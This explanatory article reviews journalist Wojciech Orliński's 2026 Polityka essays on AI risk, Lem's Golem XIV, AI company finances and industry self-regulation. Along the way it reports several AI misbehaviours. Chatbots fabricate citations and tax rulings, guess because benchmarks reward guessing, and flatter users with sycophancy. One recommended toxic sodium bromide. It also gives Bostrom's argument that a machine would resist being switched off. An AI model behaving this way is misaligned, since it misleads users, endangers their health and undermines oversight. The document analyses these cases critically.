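# Wojciech Orliński on ChatGPT and the hype around generative AI

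## Who Orliński is and where he writes about AI

Wojciech Orliński (born 1969 in Warsaw) is a Polish journalist, blogger and science-fiction writer who also teaches chemistry. He has written a biography of Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish novelist best known abroad for *Solaris*. In the autumn of 2026 he published two articles on artificial intelligence in the Polish weekly *Polityka*. They cover large language models and the companies that sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write answers, essays and code.

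Orliński has a chemistry degree from the University of Warsaw but made his career in newspapers. He started at *Gazeta Wyborcza*, one of Poland's main dailies, in 1997 and was a regular columnist there until 2021. According to the author's note under his *P jak… dochód* (2026), one of the two *Polityka* articles, he was a journalist at the paper until 2024. The dates can both be right if he gave up the column in 2021 but kept writing for the paper. The difference matters a little here because ChatGPT came out between those dates.

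From 2011 to 2021 he was also president of the Solidarity trade union at Agora, the company that publishes *Gazeta Wyborcza*. He belonged to the Polish Socialist Party in the 1990s, and his Polish translation of Isaiah Berlin's biography of Karl Marx came out in 1999. His one alternate-history novel, *Polska nie istnieje* ("Poland Does Not Exist", 2015), imagines that the American rail strike of 1877 set off a socialist revolution. His long-held political views on labour and capital probably inform what he writes about the aims of technology companies.

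He began teaching in 2020 and now works at Liceum Chocimska, a secondary school in Warsaw. His teaching also comes up in his journalism. In *Witaj, szkoło* (2026) ("Hello, School"), a column for the start of the school year, he answers a pupil's question about why anyone should bother with school when there is good money in doing nails, cage fighting or clowning on TikTok. He replies that most such careers are short, since nail styles go out of fashion and cage fighters ruin their health. An education, he argues, brings no quick money but makes it easier to adapt when things change. He concedes that the young have a case against such advice, since in Poland no tip on earning a living has stayed good for thirty years. The column is not about AI, but it gives a fair idea of his manner, which is joking, a little grumpy and wary of whatever currently looks like easy money.

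### The books and blogs

Three of his books are about Lem. *Co to są sepulki?* ("What Are Sepulki?", 2007) is an encyclopaedic guide, named after a word that Lem used in his stories and never explained. *Lem. Życie nie z tej ziemi* ("Lem: A Life Out of This World", 2017) is a biography, and *Lem w PRL-u* (2021) covers Lem's life under communist rule in Poland. Orliński also wrote a story, "Stanlemian", which appeared in 2011 in two anthologies devoted to Lem, one Polish and one English. Lem wrote about thinking machines for much of his life, so Orliński had been reading and explaining fiction about artificial minds for at least fifteen years before chatbots became a consumer product.

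Two of his other books are about the internet. *Człowiek, który wynalazł internet* ("The Man Who Invented the Internet", 2019) is a biography of Paul Baran, the Polish-born American engineer who in the early 1960s worked out how to send messages through a network in small separate blocks. *Internet. Czas się bać* ("The Internet: Time to Be Afraid", 2013) attacks the belief that the internet is a force for good and sets out its dangers. It appeared nine years before ChatGPT, when enthusiasm for the internet was still common, so his distrust of promises about new technology predates the current wave of AI. The book is about the internet, though, and shouldn't be read as an argument about language models.

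Orliński keeps two blogs, *Ekskursje w dyskursie* ("Excursions into Discourse") in Polish and *Eastsplaining* in English.

### His articles on AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *O poprawności językowej tekstów generowanych przez SI na przykładzie ChatuGPT*, a study of the chatbot's language mistakes, Mazur (2024) describes it as an application built on a large language model. Programs that make pictures from written descriptions came a little earlier. OpenAI first showed Dall-E in January 2021, and Midjourney became popular in July 2022. Węcel, Sawiński and colleagues (2023) recount in *Artificial intelligence—friend or foe in fake news campaigns* that ChatGPT did something similar for conversation and had a million users within a week.

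Orliński's two *Polityka* articles on the subject came almost four years later:

- **29 September 2026:** Orliński's *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* (2026) ("AI, or Scenarios for the End of the World") is an essay on researchers' warnings that AI could kill people, read through Lem's fiction. It ran in the science section, and its title in print was "Życzenie śmierci" ("Death Wish").
- **25 October 2026:** *P jak… dochód* ("P as in… Income") is a column on the income that AI companies report and on the idea that the industry should regulate itself. This is the date of the online version; the print issue carries the date 20 October.

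Orliński presents the October column as a kind of postscript to the essay because, he says, a lot can happen in this industry between one issue of a weekly and the next. Unlike the essay, the column ran among *Polityka*'s *felietony*, a Polish newspaper form that is short, personal and often ironic, and in which readers expect exaggeration. It should not be held to quite the same standard as a research report, although its factual claims can still be right or wrong.

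The two articles show Orliński's views in the autumn of 2026, but not what he wrote about AI between 2022 and 2025 or whether he had changed his mind.

ИноСМИ (InoSMI), a Russian state-owned site that translates the foreign press, posted a Russian version of the essay on 11 October under a new headline, *"Он убьет нас всех"* (2026), or "It Will Kill Us All". The Polish introduction calls the distrust that met the researchers' warnings understandable and adds that Lem described long ago how the thing might happen. ИноСМИ's summary makes a stronger claim, that *Polityka* asserts it may very well happen. Anyone who first reads Orliński in this translation will think him more certain of doom than the Polish introduction suggests.

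### How a language model writes

His criticisms are hard to judge without some idea of how a chatbot answers a question. A language model produces text one token at a time, through a process called next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

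The probabilities come from training. The program is given a stretch of real text with the continuation hidden and predicts the next token. Its internal numbers are then adjusted slightly to make the true next token more probable. Over an enormous amount of text, these adjustments build up a detailed record of which words tend to follow which others in different contexts. *Jak działa ChatGPT…* (2024) ("How ChatGPT Works"), a Polish explainer, demonstrates this by using GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, to find the five most likely next words after the English phrase "the funniest". The explainer draws on a well-known blog post by Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software used for the demonstration.

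Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen to make the point easy to see. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 70% |
| Sydney | 25% |
| all other words together | 5% |

If the program samples, meaning it picks at random according to these figures, it will write "Canberra" about seven times in ten and "Sydney" about one time in four. The sentence with "Sydney" is false, but it is just as fluent as the true one, and the program produces it in the same way. The mistake can also grow, because once "Sydney" is on the page, the program uses it to predict the next words, and a remark about the harbour or the opera house becomes likely.

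Developers can make the picking less random. A common method is to adjust a setting called temperature, or T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With T = 0.5, each probability is squared. If we count the "other words" as a single word, "Canberra" rises to about 88% and "Sydney" drops to about 11%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest word. In this example it would always be right, but only because the likeliest word happens to be the true one. False statements can come from bad probabilities as well as from random picking. If training had left "Sydney" at 70% and "Canberra" at 25%, the same setting would give the wrong answer every time.

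A current model would put nearly all of its probability on "Canberra", because that fact appears so often in its training text. Errors are more likely on obscure matters, such as the title of a minor article or the date of a local event, where the training text contains little information and many continuations are about equally probable.

After the first round of training on text, companies also train today's chatbots on feedback. People or other programs rate the answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Many systems can also use search and other tools. The model writes a request, and separate software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text before the model continues. In the invented example, a search result with the words "Canberra, the capital of Australia" would push the probability of "Canberra" close to 100%. The model would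 still be picking the next token, but the text would already contain the answer.

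## What he says language models are and how they go wrong

Orliński (2026) opens *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata. Lem już to opisał* by saying that anyone looking at the little window of a chatbot finds it hard to believe that it could hurt us. He asks how it would do so and what for, and complains that researchers avoid both questions, which makes their warnings even harder to believe. His doubt is about the missing explanation, and he doesn't argue that the program is too stupid to be dangerous. In this opening, he names no particular model and doesn't make the familiar sceptical argument that a chatbot is only a statistical text generator.

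Orliński's complaint about researchers isn't quite fair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* (2014) to these two questions. His answer to "what for?" is that a machine wouldn't need malice. It could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, and that alone could set it against people. The complaint better fits the one-sentence statement that many AI researchers signed in 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't explain how extinction might happen.

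### What he takes from Lem

Orliński says that since the experts won't supply the picture, we must use our imagination, and luckily Lem has already done that for us. He adds that Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and that some leading AI researchers are Poles. His examples are Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, who became its chief scientist in 2024. He concludes that we may safely assume Lem inspired the warnings too. This is a guess, perhaps a joking one, because Lem's popularity and the researchers' nationality don't show where the warnings came from. In the Russian translation on ИноСМИ, the claim is only that Lem "partly" inspired them.

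He then sorts Lem's fiction into jokes and forecasts. He counts "Tragedia pralnicza" ("The Washing Machine Tragedy"), about the trouble people have with ever more intelligent washing machines, as a joke. Orliński says Lem got the idea when automatic washing machines went on sale in the West, a good ten years before they reached Polish homes. Lem seriously tried to predict the future in only a minority of his fiction, and Orliński picks *Golem XIV* from that group.

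*Golem XIV* has hardly any plot. It belongs to what critics call Lem's apocrypha, his introductions to and reviews of books that don't exist. The supposed book is a set of lectures that an immensely powerful artificial intelligence gives to its supervisors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2026, with an introduction dated 2027. Lem published the introduction in 1973. The idea evidently gripped him, since he went on to write the lectures and an afterword dated 2047, and the complete work appeared in 1981. In the text on ИноСМИ, Orliński remarks that it will be interesting to reread it in the real 2047, if artificial intelligence kindly allows us to.

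The danger he draws from the book starts with the American army, which builds the Golem machines because it wants an ideal electronic commander. On a modern battlefield the side that decides faster wins, and time is lost if a computer has to pass its recommendation to a human officer, who thinks it over before giving the order. The obvious solution, Orliński writes with some sarcasm, is to get rid of the unnecessary middleman. At first everything goes smoothly, but in about 2023 by the novel's calendar, the programme starts to malfunction.

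This is the strongest argument in the essay, and it doesn't depend on Lem. Each side has a reason to remove the human check because the other side might do so first, even if both would be safer keeping it. The argument applies even to a mediocre machine, provided it is fast, and its mistakes would take effect because nobody would be left to catch them. One could object that few military decisions have to be made in seconds and that governments can agree to keep a person in charge of the most serious ones. These objections limit the argument to some kinds of decision but don't refute it.

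Orliński also credits Lem with foresight about the chip business. In the novel, the work speeds up early in the twenty-first century, when the engineers stop building physical prototypes and simulate each new machine on a "Federal Information Network". He reads this as a forecast of "fabless" manufacturing, in which a company such as Nvidia designs chips and contractors make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. This impresses him more than the network's resemblance to the internet, since working prototypes of such networks existed by 1973. In ИноСМИ's version, he jokes that Steve Jobs lost a lot of money by insisting on doing everything himself because he hadn't read Lem. The parallel is loose, since simulating a machine before anyone builds it is a design method, while fabless manufacturing concerns who owns the factory.

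Golem's fate makes Lem's book hard to use as a warning. In *Projekt Golem XXV*, Mariusz Wojewoda (2025), a philosopher at the University of Silesia, recounts that an earlier model, Golem VI, is supreme commander of NATO's global manoeuvres, and that the engineers switch off Golem XIII because it shows signs of schizophrenia and nobody can communicate with it. Golem XIV rebels by giving up strategy for philosophy. It assesses visitors' intelligence and throws them out of the room, politicians and military commanders above all. Lem writes that nearly all human motives are foreign to it and that power doesn't interest it.

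Wojewoda takes almost the opposite of a killer-machine story from this, concluding that people have more to fear from other people who use AI against them, such as managers who use it to get more work out of their staff. The book does support Orliński in one respect, because it shows that an army can pay for a general and get something else, which is a real warning about control. But a machine that refuses to fight is poor evidence that machines will kill us. To reach that conclusion, a reader has to add a machine with worse intentions, or one that makes mistakes while it controls something vital.

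The caption to Marta Frej's illustration in *Polityka* suggests what the vital things might be. It lists air traffic control, the safety of nuclear power plants, trains, factories and the chemical composition of tap water, all of which now run over the network, according to the caption. The harmless-looking chat window is therefore only the part of the system that most people see.

Harm can also come through the window, though on a far smaller scale than the end of the world. In *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy* ("The Four Horsemen of the AI-pocalypse"), Biecek retells a case from the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* that gives a clear answer to Orliński's "How?" A man who had read that too much table salt was bad for him asked ChatGPT what he could use instead of sodium chloride. It suggested sodium bromide, a toxic compound that doctors once gave as a sedative. He bought some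 online, took it for three months and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning, an illness so rare today that the doctors had to look it up in old textbooks.

All of this is consistent with a low opinion of AI marketing. In his October column, Orliński describes the essay as a reminder of Lem's warnings, so he means the danger seriously despite the jokes. Hype can even increase the danger, because a waterworks that believes a salesman's claims about a program may let it set the chlorine dose unsupervised. Orliński would contradict himself only if he also believed that language models can never become very capable, since Golem is very capable, but the essay doesn't depend on that belief.

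### From predicting text to making things up

Many other sceptics believe that language models can't do serious intellectual work, and they usually argue for this in two steps. They say that training models to predict text makes them fabricate, and that models that fabricate can't do such work. Developers do train models to predict text, at least in the first round of training, but each of the two steps needs its own argument. The Lem essay isn't enough evidence to attribute either step to Orliński. The malfunctions he describes in retelling *Golem XIV* are Lem's inventions, not errors that he caught ChatGPT making in his classroom or in answers about Lem.

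Przemysław Biecek, who works on AI at two Warsaw universities, objects to calling a language algorithm's fabrications "hallucinations". In psychiatry the word means seeing or hearing what isn't there, but a language algorithm perceives nothing and generates text from statistical patterns. The better word is "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with something false without intending to lie. Even that word needs care, because a person who confabulates is convinced that the story is true, and it is far from clear that a program is convinced of anything.

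Two cases topped a poll that Biecek ran on the worst AI blunders of 2025. The Polish firm Exdrog had made the best offer, 15.5 million złoty, for maintaining roads in the Małopolska region. Exdrog had to justify the price because it looked suspiciously low, and it submitted 280 pages of AI-generated explanation that cited official tax rulings. A competitor checked the rulings and found that some did not exist. The appeals body for public tenders disqualified Exdrog. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte charged the government 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page report on penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a lawyer at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that did not exist. Deloitte admitted using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and returned part of the fee.

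Voters picked these cases because they were spectacular, so we can't use them to estimate how often models invent things, only to see what the inventions look like. Tax rulings and footnotes both have standard forms. A model sees thousands of examples of these forms in training, but perhaps only one mention of any particular ruling, or none.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into mathematics. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the problem, though anyone can check the proofs. They begin with an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random, and sort them using the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

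share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of errors when sorting − (number of true answers ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap.

The calibration gap measures how far off the model's probabilities are, on average, at the cut-off used to sort true statements from false ones. Training on prediction tends to keep this gap small. A question about somebody's birthday has one true answer and 364 false ones, so the ratio of true answers to false ones is negligible too. If the model then sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, it will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. So a program that can't tell true statements from false ones in some area can't reliably write true ones there, however fluent it is.

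Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next one. Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for such facts from the share that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, a model fresh from its first round of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, because many facts seen only once suggest that the text leaves out many more. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

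Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for models' failure to admit when they don't know something. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a guess always has the higher expected score. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess, much as pupils do in an exam that takes no marks off for mistakes.

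They propose stating a required confidence level, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and guessing gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

OpenAI's own post about the paper shows how much the scoring can hide. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI made deliberately hard:

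| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini would rank first if only right answers counted, although it was wrong nearly three times as often as the other model. Both models date from 2025, and the test questions are much harder than most questions people ask, so these percentages can't be used as the error rate of models on sale in late 2026. But they show that two programs trained to predict text can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods.

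That makes "therefore they fabricate" too strong. Kalai and colleagues say fabrication isn't inevitable, since a system can decline to answer when it is unsure. Prediction makes models prone to fabricate, and later training and scoring determine how much fabrication reaches the user. A search tool also helps if it finds the right page.

Later training can also add faults. When people rate answers, they tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, and the model learns to agree. Biecek tells of the American YouTuber Eddy Burback, who spent a month feeding ChatGPT absurd claims, including that he was the cleverest baby in the world in 1996. ChatGPT praised the achievement and asked for details. When he proposed a diet of baby food to recover his lost genius, it recommended products. This was a stunt, but OpenAI itself admitted that GPT-4o's flattery could do psychological harm and withdrew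 the most flattering version. Even a model trained on plenty of text about how babies develop can go along with such claims, because raters preferred answers that agreed with them.

### Whether a text predictor can do serious work

Predicting a text can take more than parroting, depending on the text. The step from fabrication to "no serious intellectual work" looks natural if one pictures all prediction as parroting. But to complete every sum like "4817 + 2936 =" correctly, a program needs some method of adding, since it can't have seen them all. To continue a proof correctly, it needs something that functions as mathematical reasoning, whatever we call it. Training may not produce such a thing, but nobody can rule it out from the training method, so one has to look at results.

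In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had built a good deal of their field. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis said that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work. The AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

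The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A month later, in *Polityka* itself, Rotkiewicz (2026) reported in *Zabije nas AI?* ("Will AI Kill Us?") that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove this conjecture about how the primes are distributed among the whole numbers. Because a person shared in that work, it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

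These results refute the claim that language models can't do serious intellectual work, but they don't show that the models have stopped making things up. A Lean proof with a false step fails the check, so a system can produce any amount of nonsense and still end with something true. Exdrog's 280 pages went through no such check until a competitor did one. Companies also publish the problems their models solve, but mostly keep the failed attempts private.

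Models do less well on ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

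This is one organisation judging its own kind of work by its own standards, and a strict employer might fail some people too. Still, the faults it listed are interesting because they aren't fabrications. A report can cite everything correctly and miss the point. The sceptics' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Epoch's result any better than it explains the proofs. Whether a task has an easy and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones seems to matter more. A proof checker provides this for mathematics, but there is no equivalent for deciding what a reader most needs to know.

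Orliński does not answer these results in either *Polityka* article, and he could hardly have done so. The essay came out on 29 September, and OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, the day after his column went online, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (*The New York Times*, 2026). The results would weaken his argument less than that of a critic who had relied on chatbots being stupid. His best point was that everyone is tempted to cut out the human commander to save time, and more capable machines make that temptation stronger. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason to keep the human commander.

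## What he says about the companies' profits, warnings and promises

Orliński opens his October column by advising readers to remember a certain abbreviation whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announce income from their language models. He writes that this income exists only on an assumption, and "you know which one". He spells out neither the abbreviation nor the assumption in this introduction, which makes the claim unclear, but we can still check what the companies' income depends on.

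Orliński's word for income is *dochód*, which strictly means what remains after costs, while *przychód*, or revenue, is everything a company takes in from sales. People confuse the two in everyday Polish, much as English speakers do with "earnings". (The title, "P as in… Income", is a deliberate mismatch, since *dochód* begins with D.) Orliński would be wrong if he meant revenue, because customers pay these companies billions of dollars, but he has a good case if he meant income in the strict sense. That case is much stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic.

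### Whether the companies make a profit

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October, the day after the column went online, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, had already reported from a leaked draft that the company lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which figures in its official filing are used. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the second of which covers an amended version filed a week later.

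| | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted profit | 1.6 | about 2.5 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. For the adjusted figure, Anthropic leaves out some charitable donations and the shares it gives its staff as pay. The 2.5 is calculated from the 15% margin it reported. The net result includes everything else, mostly a charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, those shares are worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though the company pays no cash. This charge made up $72.4 billion of the loss for the first half of the year. Because it came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, the net result is a poor guide to whether selling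 a chatbot is profitable.

One cost is enough to turn the summer's operating loss into a profit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the loss as $567 million and notes that the costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Leave those charges out, and the result in millions of dollars is

−567 + 2,000 = 1,433,

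a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Leaving out staff shares as well accounts for most of the further step to $2.5 billion. The first omission seems fair to anyone who wants to know whether the product pays, since matching donations has little to do with running Claude. The second is harder to defend. Engineers who got no shares would want more cash, and the existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller slice of the company. So $1.4 billion is probably the most sensible of these figures, and it is a modest profit.

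It is also fragile. Anthropic's biggest expense is compute, the rented computing power that trains and runs its models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by the spring of 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the figure for the summer at $1.72. Anthropic blames the drop mainly on $5 billion of compute that it rented at short notice and high prices.

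Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion from July to September. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $10.1 billion. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the quarter.

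OpenAI's loss shrank from 150% of revenue to 109%, but those percentages imply that revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters while costs grew by about $4.1 billion. Every extra dollar of sales therefore came with roughly $1.24 of extra cost. Some of that money presumably went on training future models rather than serving today's customers. OpenAI could in principle cut that spending, but for now it has plenty of revenue (*przychód*) and no profit (*dochód*).

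In October, Landymore writes, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Fast-growing companies like to quote this measure, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year on the assumption that sales will continue at the same rate.

Google is the hardest of the three to check because its parent company, Alphabet, earns large profits from advertising and cloud services and does not report separately what its Gemini models earn or cost.

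### Customers and debts

Whichever assumption Orliński had in mind, the filing suggests that Anthropic depends on sales continuing to grow very fast. Rijo reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the summer's rate. Not all of it is equally binding. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and says 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it needs the machines.

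In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the world's financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so money it invests in OpenAI can come back to it as sales.

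But there is a great deal of real demand for generative AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. People don't use a product every week, or pay six figures a year for it, only because it was hyped.

But OpenAI's summer revenue, including what businesses pay, comes to only about $2.80 a month for each of its 1.2 billion users, while its costs, even without staff shares, come to about $5.80. Competition makes the gap harder to close. Nolan found in Anthropic's filing that lower prices and discounts had cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A technology can be enormously useful and still be bad for those who lent the money, if most of the benefit goes to its customers.

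### The rebellion in quotation marks

In the essay on Lem, Orliński had discussed the demands of "rebel researchers" who want regulation and slower development. In the column, he explains the quotation marks by saying that many of these researchers issue their critical manifestos with their superiors' approval, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is himself among the loudest protesters.

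Orliński is mocking the word "rebellion" here. He doesn't make the argument, which many sceptics do, that companies warn about dangerous AI in order to advertise powerful AI. A paragraph later he calls the phrase "industry self-regulation" terrifying, which suggests he thinks there is something to regulate.

He is right about Amodei, who called on the leading firms to slow down in September 2026. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played the danger down. If warnings were simply good for business, Huang and Zuckerberg would probably have issued them too.

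Amodei does have something to gain from his warnings. They make his product sound formidable, and a slowdown that applied to every company would suit one already near the front. Nolan notes that Anthropic lists losing staff who joined for its safety mission as a risk to investors. None of this makes the warnings false or insincere. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from talk of fires, but fires are still a real danger. Amodei's interest is a reason to check his warnings against other evidence of the danger, because we can't tell from his motives whether his models are safe.

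A better sign of Amodei's sincerity is whether he asks for anything that could hurt him. *Kto trzyma hamulec?* ("Who Holds the Brake?"), from the Polish newsletter Historical Imagination Lab, discusses an essay in which he calls for public authorities to have the power to block dangerous models. It also recounts how such a power can hurt his own business. In June 2026 a government decision took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market three days after they went on sale, and nearly two weeks later customers still couldn't get them. Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence. Its roughly 94 pages of risk factors include "existential risks to society", but companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't sue them later for keeping quiet.

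On 9 October, eleven days before the column's print date, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement.

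Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed. A company is entitled to protect some secrets, and safety researchers can break rules like anybody else. The case doesn't refute Orliński, who wrote "many", not "all". But his quotation marks don't fit these three well, and a reader who assumed that every critic inside the companies had the company's permission would overlook people who lost their jobs. Even by OpenAI's account, the company decided what an outside tester could learn and punished employees for going beyond that. This matters for any scheme in which the companies promise to let outsiders check them.

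### Self-regulation

Such a scheme appeared on 29 September 2026, the day Orliński's essay went online. In the column he says that when he wrote the essay, he doubted the researchers' demands would be met, but the matter was still open. Then the heads of the technology companies met Donald Trump, who promised them there would be no regulation and that "industry self-regulation" would be enough.

News reports confirm most of this. Trump said that day that he would never "stifle" AI and that the executives "have to self-police". He signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board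 read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

Orliński omits the signatories' statement that it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law. His verdict that the matter is settled goes too far, both because of that statement and because a president doesn't decide for Congress or other countries. The European Union has had a binding AI Act since 2024, although its duties take effect in stages.

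Orliński writes that "industry self-regulation as a rule ends in catastrophe", citing the financial crisis of 2008. He says people argued then that modern financial instruments were too sophisticated for officials with their "low-budget little brains", and that banking was best left to bankers, whose pay proved their genius. He also dismisses the argument that chief executives don't want to go bankrupt.

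American history supports him here. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the American stock market, started a voluntary supervision programme for the five largest investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Christopher Cox, the commission's chairman, shut the programme down in September 2008 and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". A month later Alan Greenspan, who had run the American central bank for eighteen years, told Congress of his "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had failed to protect their shareholders.

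The bankruptcy argument fails even if every executive is careful, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion considers a launch that has a 99% chance of earning it $5 billion and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage in total, including to itself. The firm's expected gain is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100, or about $4 billion. For society, the expected result is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 2,000, a loss of about $15 billion. Even a firm that wants to avoid bankruptcy would go ahead. This reasoning applies to AI at least as well as to banks, if the worst accidents are anything like what Amodei fears.

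Some of Orliński's history is oversimplified. Bear Stearns did not go bankrupt, since JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the central bank. Europe as a whole did not keep sensible rules either. Britain had to rescue Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland, and Iceland's three big banks collapsed within days of one another. Poland is a better example for his argument, because no bank there needed a bailout.

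The comparison is also flawed in important ways. Before 2008 bankers lobbied against stricter rules, while some heads of AI companies are asking for them, as Orliński himself points out. Bank supervisors knew roughly how to measure risk, by checking how much of its own money a bank had to cover its losses, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. The financial crisis spread because banks owed each other money, whereas a model that breaks into computers can do harm whether or not companies are linked by debt.

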